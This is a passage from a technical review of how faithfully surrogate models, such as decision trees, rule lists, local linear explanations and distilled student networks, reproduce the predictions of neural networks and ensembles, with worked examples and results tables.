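| Nursery | 98.8% | 12,960 | 280 | 242 | 98.5% | 53% |
| Contraception | 64.7% | 18,432 | 2,064 | 134 | 95.9% | 93% |
| Adult income | 85.4% | 108,864 | 12,802 | 553 | 99.2% | 98% |

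The more accurate networks did not need longer lists. The two most accurate had the shortest lists, and the least accurate had the third shortest. List length rises with the number of possible inputs, which is a more plausible cause, though four tasks are too few to be sure. There is also no reason in principle why accuracy should determine the size of an exact copy. In the earlier example with one threshold and several bands, the perfect model and the one with an accuracy of 0.60 both need ten leaves, while the plain threshold, with an accuracy of 0.80, needs two.

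The income list has 12,802 rules, but the training data contain only 1,793 distinct positive examples. A list of those examples would be about one-seventh as long, although it would be useless for anyone else. The rule list is so long partly because NN2Rules always tests the features in a fixed order, which, as Lal and Mithal acknowledge, splits single rules into several narrower ones. Unlike Vidal and Schiffer, they don't search for the smallest copy.

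Dropping the rules that applied to no training example worked very well for income, where 4% of the list preserved 99.2% of the network's predictions. For cars and nursery schools, it removed only about a tenth of the rules, but the short lists missed nearly half of the networks' errors. Some test examples evidently needed the dropped rules, and the networks were often wrong on those examples. Choosing rules by their use in a sample brings back the weakness that the exact copy had avoided. On the nursery data, a simplified TREPAN tree reproduced 88% of the errors, compared with 53% for the short list. For cars, the short list reproduced 54% and TREPAN 38%, but those percentages are consistent with only 7 and 5 errors out of 13.

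### Weighted sums instead of single features

A ReLU network with nine units has at most $2^9=512$ patterns of active and inactive units. A tree that can test weighted sums of features could therefore copy the income network with 512 leaves, each holding a linear formula. NN2Rules needs thousands of rules because each condition tests a single feature, so it must represent slanted boundaries as many small steps.

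*Towards Interpretable ANNs* (2020) presents a method for building such trees of weighted sums, with one level for each hidden unit. The number of leaves can double with every unit, so 20 units can produce more than a million leaves. In *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025) avoid most of this growth by building only the branches that training examples reach, so the tree can't have more leaves than there are training examples. In their tests on three small datasets, the running time grew slightly faster than the number of hidden units. They extrapolate that 10,000 units would take 3 to 30 minutes, though the memory required could reach 630 gigabytes.

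The copy is exact wherever it has branches, but a new input may activate a pattern of units that no training example did, and the tree has no branch for that pattern until somebody adds one. Monke and colleagues also concede that the trees may be too complex to understand. They use them to calculate how much each feature contributes to the output, and give people those figures. This is a reasonable use of an exact copy, but a ranking of features isn't a surrogate that anyone can run on a new applicant.

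### Exact only where it matters

An exact copy has leaves for applicants who will never exist, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of repayment history. Some recent methods for shrinking ensembles save space by guaranteeing identical predictions only for plausible inputs. They build on *Free Lunch in the Forest* (2024), which describes how to discard trees from a boosted ensemble and reweight the rest without changing any prediction. The algorithm repeatedly searches for an input on which the old and new ensembles differ, and adjusts the weights until no such input exists. *PINE* (2026) limits the guarantee to a region calibrated to contain the kind of data the ensemble normally receives. The combinatorial optimization survey describes another method, whose guarantee also excludes inputs on which the original ensemble had low confidence.

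These methods still produce ensembles, so they don't give the risk officers a model they can read. But the same relaxation could make a single tree smaller. The bank would have to watch for changes in its applicants, since PINE's guarantee may weaken when the data shift. Leaving out low-confidence cases would also exempt the borderline applicants, whom an auditor may most want to examine.

### Reading hundreds of leaves

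No one can understand a tree with hundreds of leaves as a whole. In one experiment, *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (2025) compresses large ensembles into models with hundreds of rules, and it explicitly doesn't present those models as interpretable. Five of the eight rule lists in the table above also have hundreds of rules, and the other three have more than 130 each.

A large copy is more useful for explaining one decision than for explaining the whole model. A balanced tree with 512 leaves applies only nine tests to each applicant. In Gossen and Steffen's breast cancer diagram, classifying a patient took about 18 steps on average, while the forest had millions of nodes. If an exact tree refuses an applicant after nine tests, the ensemble will refuse every other applicant with the same nine answers, which a sampled surrogate can't guarantee.

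The risk officers can also search an exact copy by computer. To check whether the ensemble ever refuses someone who earns more than $100,000 and has no debts, a program can go through the leaves and list every refusal such a person could reach. This search finds every exception, whereas testing generated applicants could miss a rare one. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* uses its stacked trees this way because several questions that are hard to answer for a forest take only polynomial time for a single tree. But that time depends on the size of the tree, so the approach works only if the copy fits in the computer.

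If the tree copy is small enough to read, the bank can make its decisions with it instead of the ensemble and lose no accuracy.

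## Fidelity as one network becomes more accurate or more complex

A surrogate small enough to read usually can't copy a complex model exactly, so its fidelity may change whenever the model does. The most direct test would be to train one network on one task, refit a small surrogate at many points during training, and plot the surrogate's fidelity on held-out data against the network's accuracy. None of the experiments below does this, but unlike Craven and Shavlik's comparison of four domains, they keep the task fixed while varying the network's training time, size, or depth, or a penalty for being hard to imitate.

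### Training time

Neural networks usually learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the network's weights slightly after each small batch of examples. In *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) measured how much of a network's performance a much simpler classifier could explain at each stage of training. In most of their experiments the simpler classifier was linear, which means it compares a weighted sum of its inputs with a threshold and so has a flat decision boundary.

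They measure success by mutual information instead of accuracy. Write $Y$ for the true label, $F$ for the network's prediction and $L$ for the linear classifier's prediction. $I(F;Y)$ is the number of bits by which knowing $F$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$. If there are two equally common classes and errors are equally common in both, a classifier at chance level provides 0 bits, one with an accuracy of 80% provides 0.28, one with 90% provides 0.53, and a perfect one provides 1. $I(F;Y\mid L)$ is the information that $F$ still adds for someone who already knows $L$. The difference between the two is the part of the network's success that the linear classifier accounts for:

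$$\mu_Y(F;L)=I(F;Y)-I(F;Y\mid L)$$

Suppose the network is always right and the linear classifier is right 80% of the time. The network's output gives 1 bit of information about the label, but only 0.72 bits beyond what the linear classifier's output already gives, so $\mu$ is 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits. This is the largest value $\mu$ can take, because it equals all the information the linear classifier's output gives about the label.

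A linear classifier can account for everything a network gets right beyond chance without matching the network closely. Suppose the classifier is right on 75% of inputs, and the network gives the same answers except that it reverses a random 30% of them. The network's accuracy is then 60%. The reversals contain no information about the labels, so $I(F;Y\mid L)$ is 0, but the linear classifier's fidelity to the network is only 70%.

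Nakkiran and colleagues used four two-class tasks. The first is to separate handwritten digits 0 to 4 from digits 5 to 9. The next two use CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. One is to separate animals from objects, and the other is to separate the first five classes from the last five. The fourth task is synthetic, with 100 random inputs and a boundary shaped like a sine wave.

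Training went through two main phases in all four cases. The linear classifier accounted for most of the network's success until step $T_0$, when the network first performed as well as the linear classifier. After that, $\mu$ levelled off near the linear classifier's own performance while the network continued to improve, so the later gains came from patterns the linear classifier couldn't express. The network also retained the linear part of what it had learned, even when training continued until it fitted every training example.

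| Task | Linear classifier's accuracy | Share of the network's success it accounts for at $T_0$ | Same share for a random-error classifier | Estimated agreement at $T_0$ | Agreement if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87% | 79% | 52% | 87% | 77% |
| Animals or objects | 75% | 80% | 31% | 85% | 63% |
| First or last five classes | 58% | 74% | 2% | 80% | 51% |
| Synthetic sine wave | 80% | 74% | 27% | 83% | 68% |

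The random-error classifier is as informative about the labels as the linear one, but its errors are random. Nakkiran and colleagues report the first three columns. The last two follow from their figures if the classes are balanced, errors are evenly spread over both classes, and the network and the linear classifier have equal accuracy at $T_0$. In their text, the figures of 80% and 31% are for the split into first and last five classes, but in their table they are for animals and objects. The table must be right, because a random-error classifier with an accuracy of 58% could account for only 2 or 3%.

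By these estimates, the linear classifier and the network still disagreed on 13 to 20% of test examples at $T_0$, although the linear classifier accounted for about three quarters of the network's success. The result is weakest for digits, where agreement was only about 10 points higher than it would have been if the two models' errors were independent.

For three of the tasks, Nakkiran and colleagues fitted the linear classifier to the true labels, so it wasn't strictly a surrogate. For the remaining task, separating the first five classes from the last five, many linear classifiers do about equally well, so the researchers chose one by fitting it to the network's outputs at $T_0$.

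### What the two phases imply for fidelity

If the phases were perfectly clean, the fidelity of the fixed linear classifier would follow directly from the accuracies. Before $T_0$, the network would add nothing for someone who knows the linear answer. After $T_0$, the linear classifier would add nothing for someone who knows the network's answer. With balanced classes and evenly spread errors, this gives

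$$f=\frac{a+s-1}{2s-1}\ \text{ before } T_0,\qquad f=\frac{a+s-1}{2a-1}\ \text{ after } T_0$$

where $a$ is the network's accuracy and $s$ the linear classifier's. For a linear classifier with an accuracy of 75%, fidelity would rise from 70% when the network is right 60% of the time to 100% when it is right 75% of the time. It would then fall to 81% for a network with an accuracy of 90%, and to 75% for a perfect one. The real phases overlap, so the peak is lower. For animals and objects it would be nearer the estimated 85%.

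The rise before $T_0$ may be due to keeping the linear classifier fixed. A surrogate refitted at every step could match the network much better early on, because a network that has barely started training may be easy to imitate even though it is usually wrong. *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (2024) describes an early stage in which a network learns the best single answer to give for every input. A surrogate with a single leaf would match such a network perfectly. With refitting, fidelity might therefore start too high to rise further.

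Refitting the surrogate can't prevent fidelity from falling if the network becomes accurate enough. Once the network is more accurate than any surrogate of the permitted type can be, the earlier upper bound on fidelity drops by one percentage point for each point of accuracy the network gains. In the task of separating the first five classes from the last five, the best linear classifier is right about 58% of the time. Nakkiran and colleagues trained an 18-layer network on this task, and its accuracy passed 90%. No linear surrogate could match that network on more than about 68% of test images. The estimated agreement of 80% at $T_0$ comes from a smaller network, but the same limit applies to any network that reaches 90% on this task.

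A more complex surrogate raises the limit on fidelity. Nakkiran and colleagues trained networks of two, four and six layers on the predictions of a fully trained 18-layer network. They then compared each small network with the 18-layer network at the stage of its training when the two performed equally well. The small networks accounted for 68, 72 and 72% of the larger network's success at that stage, compared with 20, 31 and 40% for random-error classifiers. The figures for the random-error classifiers imply that the small networks were right on roughly 73, 78 and 82% of test images. If so, they could match the finished 18-layer network on at most about 83, 88 and 92%.

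Here too, training the small networks on the large network's predictions instead of the labels makes less difference than it seems. The predictions were for the large network's own training images, which it may have fitted almost perfectly, so they may have been nearly identical to the labels.

Later theory supports the idea that networks learn in stages, though only under restrictions. *SGD learning on neural networks* (2023) conjectures that when a target depends on only a few directions in the input space, SGD learns it one part at a time. It proves a version of this for two-layer networks with normally distributed inputs, under technical assumptions about the training. *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (2022) makes a related claim about the distributions that networks learn. If a network learns its harder patterns one at a time, a small surrogate's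 fidelity may fall in steps, with long flat stretches between them.

### When complexity grows without accuracy

A network can also become more complicated without becoming more accurate. Nakkiran and colleagues illustrate this with points on a disc, split into two classes by a wavy boundary, with 10% of the labels flipped. The network's boundary was almost straight at first, then followed the wave, and finally bent around the flipped points as well. A small surrogate could reproduce fewer of these later bends, and the last ones come from the flipped labels rather than the task.

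Memorising wrong labels does not always make a network harder to imitate on new data, though. Nakkiran and colleagues analyse a linear model with far more input features than training examples. Feature 1 matches the label except in a fraction $p$ of cases. Each example also has one other active feature, which few or no other examples share. They prove that, when trained from a suitable starting point, the model uses these rare features to memorise every training label, including the wrong ones, but still relies on feature 1 for nearly all new examples.

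A surrogate that tests only feature 1 would therefore match this model on almost every new example but on only a fraction $1-p$ of the training examples. With 10% of the labels wrong, its fidelity would be about 90% on the training data and close to 100% on new data. The points with flipped labels on the disc have a different effect because new points can fall right beside them.

The starting point of training also matters in practice. In another illustration, Nakkiran and colleagues started training from two networks that each fitted 88% of the training set. One had reached that level through ordinary training. The other had also learned a set of random labels, which gave it a needlessly complicated boundary. With further training, the second network fitted all of its training data but became no more accurate on new data. Two networks can thus fit their training data equally well but differ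 greatly in how hard they are to imitate.

A network's decision boundary can be nonlinear even when a linear surrogate agrees closely with the network on real data. In a third illustration, nearly all the data lay along a single line. The network agreed closely with a linear classifier there, but its boundary was far from linear elsewhere. The same surrogate would therefore have had high fidelity to the network on inputs along the line and low fidelity on generated inputs away from it.

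### A penalty for being hard to imitate

Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sparsity*, take the opposite approach to most work on surrogates. Instead of looking for a better tree after training, they train the network so that a small tree can imitate it. They call this tree regularization. Training minimises

$$\text{prediction loss}+\lambda\times\text{average path length}$$

where the average path length is the average number of tests an input passes through in a tree fitted to the network's predictions. If a tree decides on 60% of the bank's applicants after two tests and on the other 40% after five, its average path length is 3.2.

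The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose one network has a prediction loss of 0.30 and needs a tree with an average path length of 20, while another has a loss of 0.34 and needs only 8. With $\lambda=0.001$ the totals are 0.320 and 0.348, so training favours the first network. With $\lambda=0.01$ they are 0.50 and 0.42, so training favours the second.

Gradient descent depends on how a small change in the weights would affect the penalty, but fitting a tree provides no such slope. Wu and colleagues therefore train a second, much smaller neural network to estimate the path length from the main network's weights, and use its slope instead. They collect examples for it by fitting real trees to the main network at various points during training, and they add randomly chosen weights because there are too few examples at first. They also refit the small network as training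 continues, since old weights are a poor guide to the current ones.

The penalty depends only on the length of the tree, so it doesn't measure how often the tree disagrees with the network. In principle, a network could get a low penalty if its boundary were so intricate that the tree-fitting program failed to approximate it and returned a short, unfaithful tree. The fidelity of the trees therefore has to be checked separately.

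### Accuracy at different strengths

One of the tasks uses hourly records from 11,786 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A recurrent network, which processes a record one step at a time, uses 35 measurements an hour to predict five outcomes, including whether the patient is on a ventilator. The network has 100 hidden units. Wu and colleagues report accuracy as the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that the network gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The path lengths below are totals for five trees, one for each outcome.

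| Penalty strength $\lambda$ | AUC for ventilation | Total path length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.878 | 94.2 |
| 1 | 0.874 | 82.0 |
| 70 | 0.881 | 61.0 |
| 300 | 0.868 | 54.2 |
| 2,000 | 0.834 | 48.2 |
| 5,000 | 0.675 | 26.1 |
| 8,000 | 0.503 | 13.4 |

At a strength of 70, the penalty cut the average tree's path length by about a third, from 19 tests to about 12, without making the network less accurate. Above 300, it began to remove patterns that the network needed, and at 8,000 the network's predictions were no better than guesses.

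A synthetic task shows the same turning point. Without a penalty, a network with 20 hidden units had an AUC of 0.934 and a path length of 37.1. A penalty strength of 200 raised the AUC to 0.948 and cut the path length to 26.8, but a strength of 10,000 lowered the AUC to 0.828 and the path length to 3.4. A moderate penalty seems to remove mainly false exceptions, like the wrong bands in the earlier example with one threshold, while a strong one also removes real exceptions.

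Wu and colleagues also varied the size of the network without applying the penalty. The table compares sepsis with a speech task, in which the network recognises sounds such as "b" and "g" that briefly stop the flow of air.

| Hidden units | Sepsis: AUC for ventilation | Sepsis: total path length | Speech: AUC | Speech: path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.880 | 45.4 | 0.945 | 49.3 |
| 10 | 0.889 | 58.1 | 0.951 | 60.1 |
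| 25 | 0.890 | 62.0 | 0.955 | 62.1 |
| 50 | 0.890 | 76.5 | 0.958 | 65.0 |
| 75 | 0.884 | 87.4 | 0.962 | 69.0 |

In the speech task, larger networks were more accurate and needed longer trees. In the sepsis task, the trees grew by about 40% as the network went from 25 to 75 units, while accuracy fell slightly. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how hard a network is to imitate, even within one task. These results measure tree length, not fidelity, but restricting the surrogate to a short tree would probably reduce fidelity more for the networks that need long ones.

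### Fidelity of the penalised networks

Wu and colleagues report one fidelity figure per outcome, not one per penalty strength. The trees matched the penalised networks on 81 to 93% of test examples. Fidelity was highest for predicting the largest dose of blood-pressure drugs in the sepsis data and for two HIV outcomes, and lowest for death in hospital. The speech network was the most accurate by AUC, but its fidelity was only 85%. Differences between tasks could easily explain this, and so could the frequency of each outcome, since rare outcomes inflate agreement.

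Wu and colleagues showed the tree for death in hospital to a specialist in treating sepsis. The tree predicted a high risk for some young patients without organ failure and a low risk for some young patients with it. This odd pattern led to hypotheses about variables missing from the data. But the tree's fidelity was 81%, so some of the pattern might come from the tree and not the network. Running the network on such patients would show whether it makes the same predictions.

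The penalty also made the trees more consistent. In the synthetic task, of ten networks trained under a strong penalty from different random starting weights, seven produced trees with exactly the same structure, and the other three were close. With a weak penalty, the trees varied widely in size and shape. If the penalty was strong, a reader of one tree is therefore less likely to be misled by the effects of random starting weights.

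Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2019), in *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization*, argue that a fidelity of 100% is in some sense undesirable, because they want the network to depart from the tree on difficult examples, which a simple tree would handle badly. That is a good reason to deploy the network instead of the tree, but it doesn't help an auditor, who may care most about the difficult examples. They also warn that any tree with a fidelity of at least 95% may be too large to follow by hand.

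### A separate tree for each region

One small tree is often too simple to approximate a network's predictions for a whole population of patients. *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks* (Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2019) divides the inputs into regions that a user would recognise, such as surgical and medical patients, and fits a separate tree in each. These trees would form one larger global surrogate if they were joined at a root that splits the inputs by region.

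The first version of the penalty was the sum of the regional path lengths. This could reduce a simple region to a single answer for everyone while a more complex region stayed complex. The second version penalised only the longest regional path length, which left regions that were already simple unpenalised. But training took about nine times as long on some datasets, because two regions alternately grew more complex. The final version penalises a few of the most complex regions at once.

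On an artificial task with 250 noisy training points, the unpenalised network was 83.0% accurate, and the trees imitating it within regions had an average path length of 17.9. Penalising a single global tree gave 84.5% accuracy and a path length of 6.3. The final regional version of the penalty gave 93.1% and 8.2, so that network was both much more accurate and much easier to imitate than the unpenalised one. The sparse, noisy training data favour this result because an unpenalised network has many chance patterns to learn.

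On six real datasets, the trees agreed with the penalised networks on 87.6 to 91.0% of examples, averaging 89%. Agreement was highest on the Adult income data, where the imbalance between high and low incomes probably inflates it.

Wu and colleagues consider 89% fidelity high enough to trust the trees in most cases and low enough for the network to do better on difficult ones. Whether it does better depends on which model is right when they disagree. At 89% fidelity, a network and a tree choosing between two classes disagree on 11 of 100 cases. If the network is right in eight of those and the tree in three, the network is five percentage points more accurate overall. If, at the same fidelity, the network is right in five and the tree in six, the network's extra complexity does not improve accuracy.

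They add that the user can control fidelity through the strength of the penalty, and that with a high penalty fidelity will approach 100% but accuracy will fall. They don't report fidelities at different strengths to show how much accuracy is lost. Under an overwhelming penalty, the network gives everyone the same answer, such as approving every applicant to the bank, and a tree with no tests matches it perfectly.

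Moderate penalties reduce accuracy only slightly, but this does not show that accurate networks trained without a penalty are easy to imitate. The penalty directs training towards the rare networks that are both accurate and tree-like. An analyst who receives a finished network has to explain that particular network, which may have been trained without any preference for simple boundaries.

### Deeper networks and local surrogates

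*Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, published in March 2026, reports how surrogate fidelity varies with the number of hidden layers in the explained network. The surrogates are local, because LIME fits each one to the network's outputs on inputs generated around a single case and gives the nearest inputs the most weight. Fidelity is the R² on such inputs, averaged over many cases.

Linear surrogates lost even more fidelity than the ordinary trees. Their R² often fell below 0.2, and sometimes approached zero, once the network had three or more hidden layers. According to the paper, both kinds of surrogate lost fidelity because a linear model's flat surface and a tree's right-angled steps cannot closely follow a smooth, curved output.

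Depth can't be the whole explanation. In the paper's main experiment, every network had four hidden layers, but the fidelity of the surrogates varied greatly between datasets:

| Dataset | Linear surrogate, R² | Ordinary tree, R² | Tree with soft splits, R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.243 | 0.440 | 0.577 |
| California house prices | 0.297 | 0.890 | 0.960 |
| Breast cancer | 0.527 | 0.686 | 0.785 |
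| Ames house prices | 0.865 | 0.506 | 0.713 |
| Diabetes progression | 0.886 | 0.562 | 0.920 |

For Ames house prices, the linear surrogate was the best of the three, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that linear models are fundamentally unable to approximate deep networks. A deep network can still learn a nearly linear function when the relationship in the data is nearly linear. In the main experiment, every linear surrogate averaged at least 0.2 on all eight datasets, so the collapse in the depth experiment may also depend on how the networks in the two experiments differed.

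Some of the decline could come from R² itself, because it measures the surrogate's error relative to the variation in the network's outputs, which may be very small around a single case. Suppose the surrogate is typically off by 0.009. R² is above 0.99 if the network's outputs have a standard deviation of 0.2 in the neighbourhood, but only 0.19 if the standard deviation is 0.01. A deeper network whose output is almost constant around most cases would therefore give its surrogates a low R², even if their errors were no larger.

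A low local R² is also weak evidence of how well a global surrogate fits. Suppose a network's estimate of default risk drops from 0.5 to 0.1 at a certain income, with small ripples of up to 0.02 on either side. If half the applicants fell on each side, a global tree with one split would have an R² of about 0.995. Around an applicant far from the drop, a local surrogate would have only the ripples to fit, and its R² might be close to zero. A local surrogate can also fit well where a global one fits badly, because a network made of many flat pieces may be perfectly linear around each case and still be far too complicated for one small tree.

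Finally, the experiment plots fidelity against the number of hidden layers, which doesn't measure accuracy. An extra layer can make a network more accurate, leave its accuracy unchanged or help it overfit. Wu and colleagues' sepsis networks became slightly less accurate as they grew beyond 30 units, while the trees needed to imitate them kept getting longer.

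## Neural networks that imitate other neural networks

Nearly all the surrogates discussed so far were much simpler than the models they imitated, so it is hard to tell how much of their infidelity came from that simplicity. Knowledge distillation, which trains one neural network (the student) to reproduce the outputs of another (the teacher), helps to separate this cause from others. If the two networks have the same architecture, a perfect copy is possible because the student could have exactly the teacher's weights, so any remaining disagreement can't be due to the student being simpler.

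Engineers usually distil a network to get a smaller one that needs less compute. The student network is no easier to interpret than its teacher, but researchers measure its fidelity the same way they measure a surrogate tree's.

### The distillation loss

A classifying network computes a score $z_j$ for each class $j$ and converts the scores into probabilities. Distillation trains the student on these probabilities, usually after softening them with a temperature $\tau$:

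$$p_j=\frac{e^{z_j/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/\tau}}$$

Suppose the teacher's scores for a photograph are 4 for wolf, 2 for dog and 0 for cat. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are about 87, 12 and 2%. At a temperature of 4, they are about 51, 31 and 19%, so the student learns much more about how the teacher ranks the less likely classes. Training minimises

$$-\tau^2\sum_j p_j\log q_j$$

where $q_j$ is the student's probability at the same temperature. The loss is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. Engineers often add a second term for the true labels, but Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, left it out of their main experiments. Their students, like surrogates, learned only from the other model's outputs.

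### A copy that worked and one that didn't

Stanton and colleagues first used LeNet-5, a small network that recognises handwritten digits, as the teacher. They trained it on only 200 images so that it would make plenty of errors, and its accuracy was 84 to 86%. They then trained a student network with the same architecture to imitate it on 60,000 images of digits and up to about 700,000 other images of handwritten characters. With enough examples, the student agreed with the teacher on more than 99% of test images.

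The student copied the teacher closely even though the teacher's accuracy was mediocre. The teacher was wrong on at least 14% of the images and the student disagreed with it on fewer than 1%, so the student must have reproduced at least 93% of the teacher's errors, even if every disagreement was on an image the teacher got wrong.

The same approach failed with the 56-layer network ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. A student with the same architecture agreed with the teacher on fewer than 80% of test images, even after Stanton and colleagues added 50,000 synthetic photographs to its training set. When the teacher was an ensemble of 56-layer networks, a 110-layer student was more accurate than a 56-layer one but no more faithful to the teacher.

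### A student of another teacher

Even when two networks agree on nearly 80% of inputs, imitation may explain little of the agreement. Stanton and colleagues imagine three models with accuracies of 55, 75 and 95%. The accuracy bounds imply that the weakest agrees with the best on at most 60% of inputs, while the middle one agrees with the best on at least 70%. The middle model therefore looks like the better copy, even though all three were trained independently.

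As a control, they therefore train a second teacher independently, distil a second student from it by the same procedure, and measure how often each student agrees with the first teacher. If both students agree with it about equally often, the agreement comes from what any good model would learn from these images. In their CIFAR-100 experiments, the second student's agreement with the first teacher was often almost as high as the first student's.

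Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, extended the idea to more than 4,000 models for images, sound and text. They compared students with two controls. One starts from the teacher's initial weights but is trained on the true labels in a different order. The other is distilled from an empty teacher that gives every class the same probability. They count knowledge as transferred only if the student is significantly closer to the real teacher than both controls are. By this standard, transfer was often marginal and varied between datasets. The empty teacher frequently produced the largest gains in accuracy, so a student's improvement is poor evidence that knowledge has transferred from its teacher.

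Where transfer was substantial, distillation raised agreement on the teacher's errors more than on its correct predictions. Mason-Williams and colleagues regard this as a safety concern, which it is for anyone who plans to use the student. But their measure would also show a larger gain on errors for a perfect copy. Suppose a control agrees with the teacher on 95% of its correct predictions and 50% of its errors. A perfect copy then gains 5 points on the correct predictions and 50 on the errors, because there was more room to improve on the errors. Such a copy would be useful to risk officers looking for the ensemble's faults.

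### Too little informative data

The ResNet-56 student might have failed because its training images didn't reveal enough about the teacher. Many students can match a teacher on the same images and differ elsewhere, as overfitted trees do.

Stanton and colleagues tested this by changing the images they used to distil an ensemble of five ResNet-56 networks. With the usual random crops and flips and a temperature of 4, agreement with the ensemble on test images was 84.5%. The best alternative, blending pairs of images, raised it only to 86%. Adding random noise or images from an unrelated collection did worse than crops and flips on every measure.

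They also checked whether it matters that students usually learn from the teacher's own training images. They split the CIFAR-100 training set in half, trained teacher ensembles on one half, and compared students trained on that half, the other half, or both. The student trained only on the other half had higher fidelity to the teacher but lower accuracy than the one trained on the teacher's half.

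A likely reason is that the teacher had nearly memorised its own half, so a student trained on that half learned almost the true labels. Training on both halves gave the best results, but the student still agreed with the teacher at most about 85% of the time. Stanton and colleagues conclude that a poor choice of data is not the main obstacle.

### Failure to fit the training data

A student may also fail to match its teacher on the images it trains on. With 50,000 synthetic photographs in the training set, the ResNet-56 student agreed with its ResNet-56 teacher on only 95% of training images. When Stanton and colleagues altered the images more heavily, combining rotations, vertical flips and colour changes, training agreement dropped to 60%.

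To study this more closely, they used ResNet-20, a smaller network, and replaced a kind of layer that can make two networks with identical weights give different answers. The student agreed with its teacher on 79% of training images after the usual 300 passes through the data, and on 83% after 5,000. Adam, another common training algorithm, did worse than stochastic gradient descent.

They then started the student from a mixture of random weights and the teacher's final weights. When the teacher's share was 25% or less, the student settled on a poor solution. At 37.5%, it reached nearly 100% agreement. So a faithful student existed, but training found it only when it started close enough to the teacher's final weights. Starting the student from the teacher's initial weights made no difference, with test agreement of 77.1% compared with 77.2% from random weights.

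The ResNet-20 student underfits by the usual comparison of training and held-out fidelity, although it is by definition complex enough. Low training fidelity therefore doesn't prove that a surrogate is too simple, because the fitting procedure may have missed a good solution.

Stanton and colleagues call optimization a key reason for low fidelity, but it can't be the only one. The ResNet-56 student that agreed with its teacher on 95% of training images agreed on fewer than 80% of test images, so much of its disagreement appeared only on new data. With ordinary crops and flips, training agreement was almost perfect, but test agreement still fell well short. Stanton and colleagues describe the two problems as a trade-off, in which more varied images give the student more information about the teacher but are harder to fit.

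In *Knowledge distillation*, Beyer, Zhai and colleagues (2021) gave the teacher and student identical versions of each image and trained the student for far longer than usual. The student eventually matched the teacher's test accuracy on every dataset they tried. But the accuracy bounds imply that equal accuracy is weak evidence of fidelity.

Much more data doesn't seem to make students match their teachers completely either. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) distilled image classifiers with up to twenty times as much data as the teacher had used. Overfitting, measured as the difference between training and test fidelity, shrank roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$, where $m$ is the number of examples, as the sampling bound for trees does. Four times as much data halved it. But both fidelities approached a value below 100%, even when the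 student was larger than the teacher. Lanzillotta and colleagues advise caution because they hadn't tuned the training settings and trained for only 30 passes, so longer training might have helped here too.

### When the copy beats its teacher

A student network that always agrees with its teacher has the same accuracy, so a student can be more accurate only if it sometimes disagrees. In one experiment, Stanton and colleagues distilled a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative into a student. The teacher was right on 79.4% of test reviews and the student on 80.4%, and they agreed on 86.5%. With two classes, one model is right whenever they disagree. Of all the test reviews, the student alone was right on about 7.3% and the teacher alone on about 6.3%, which accounts for the student's one-point lead.

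Something similar happened with the identical ResNet-56 networks. The student was more accurate than its teacher when the training set was small, but its accuracy fell towards the teacher's as synthetic photographs made it more faithful.

Random disagreements with a fairly accurate teacher would usually make a student worse, so these must have followed some helpful pattern. Nagarajan, Menon and colleagues (2023), in *On student-teacher deviations in distillation*, trace it to gradient descent, which learns strong patterns in the data before weak ones. They prove that distillation exaggerates this tendency in linear regression. Suppose training stops when the teacher has learned 99% of a strong pattern and 40% of a weak one. A student that trains for equally long on the teacher's outputs learns 99% of the teacher's 99%, or about 98% of the strong pattern, but only 40% of the teacher's 40%,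 or 16% of the weak one. This makes the student more accurate if the weak pattern was mostly noise in the training labels, but less accurate if the pattern was real.

They also found signs of exaggeration in many image and text classifiers. For example, when an image classifier had low confidence in its prediction, its student often had even less confidence in that class. They showed that these signs were linked to better accuracy only in simple settings, so exaggeration is a plausible but not established explanation for better accuracy in large networks. This explanation resembles the usual one for why some trees learn more from a network than from the original labels, since in both cases the copy leaves out irregularities.

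### Stronger ensembles were easier to copy

When the teacher was an ensemble of three ResNet-56 networks instead of one, extra synthetic photographs raised both the student's fidelity and its accuracy. The ensemble was clearly more accurate than a single network could become on its own, so a student stood to lose more accuracy by departing from it. Averaging had probably also removed some of the chance errors that a student would do better not to copy.

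Stanton and colleagues compared teachers of different sizes on the film reviews and on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The student was always a single network of the same kind as the networks in the teacher.

| Task | Networks in the teacher | Teacher accuracy | Student accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 1 | 79.4% | 80.4% | 86.5% |
| Film reviews | 3 | 81.8% | 81.1% | 89.8% |
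| Film reviews | 5 | 82.2% | 81.2% | 90.8% |
| ImageNet | 1 | 74.8% | 75.3% | 85.5% |
| ImageNet | 3 | 76.4% | 75.5% | 87.8% |
| ImageNet | 5 | 76.7% | 75.6% | 88.4% |

On both tasks, the more accurate teacher was easier to imitate. For the reviews, fidelity rose by 4.3 points when the teacher went from one network to an ensemble of five. Fidelity on the teacher's correct predictions rose from 92 to 94%, and fidelity on its errors from 65 to 77%. If neither rate had changed, the two-class formulas give a gain of only 0.8 points from the teacher's higher accuracy. Most of the gain came from the ensemble's errors being easier to copy.

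Stanton and colleagues suggest that averaging smooths the scores of unlikely classes. That can't be the whole explanation for film reviews, which have only two classes. Averaging also cancels errors that one network makes because of its random starting weights, but keeps errors that most networks trained on these reviews would make. A student might make many of these shared errors even without a teacher. If so, a student of a different ensemble would also agree more with this ensemble than with a single network, and part of the higher fidelity would not come from better imitation.

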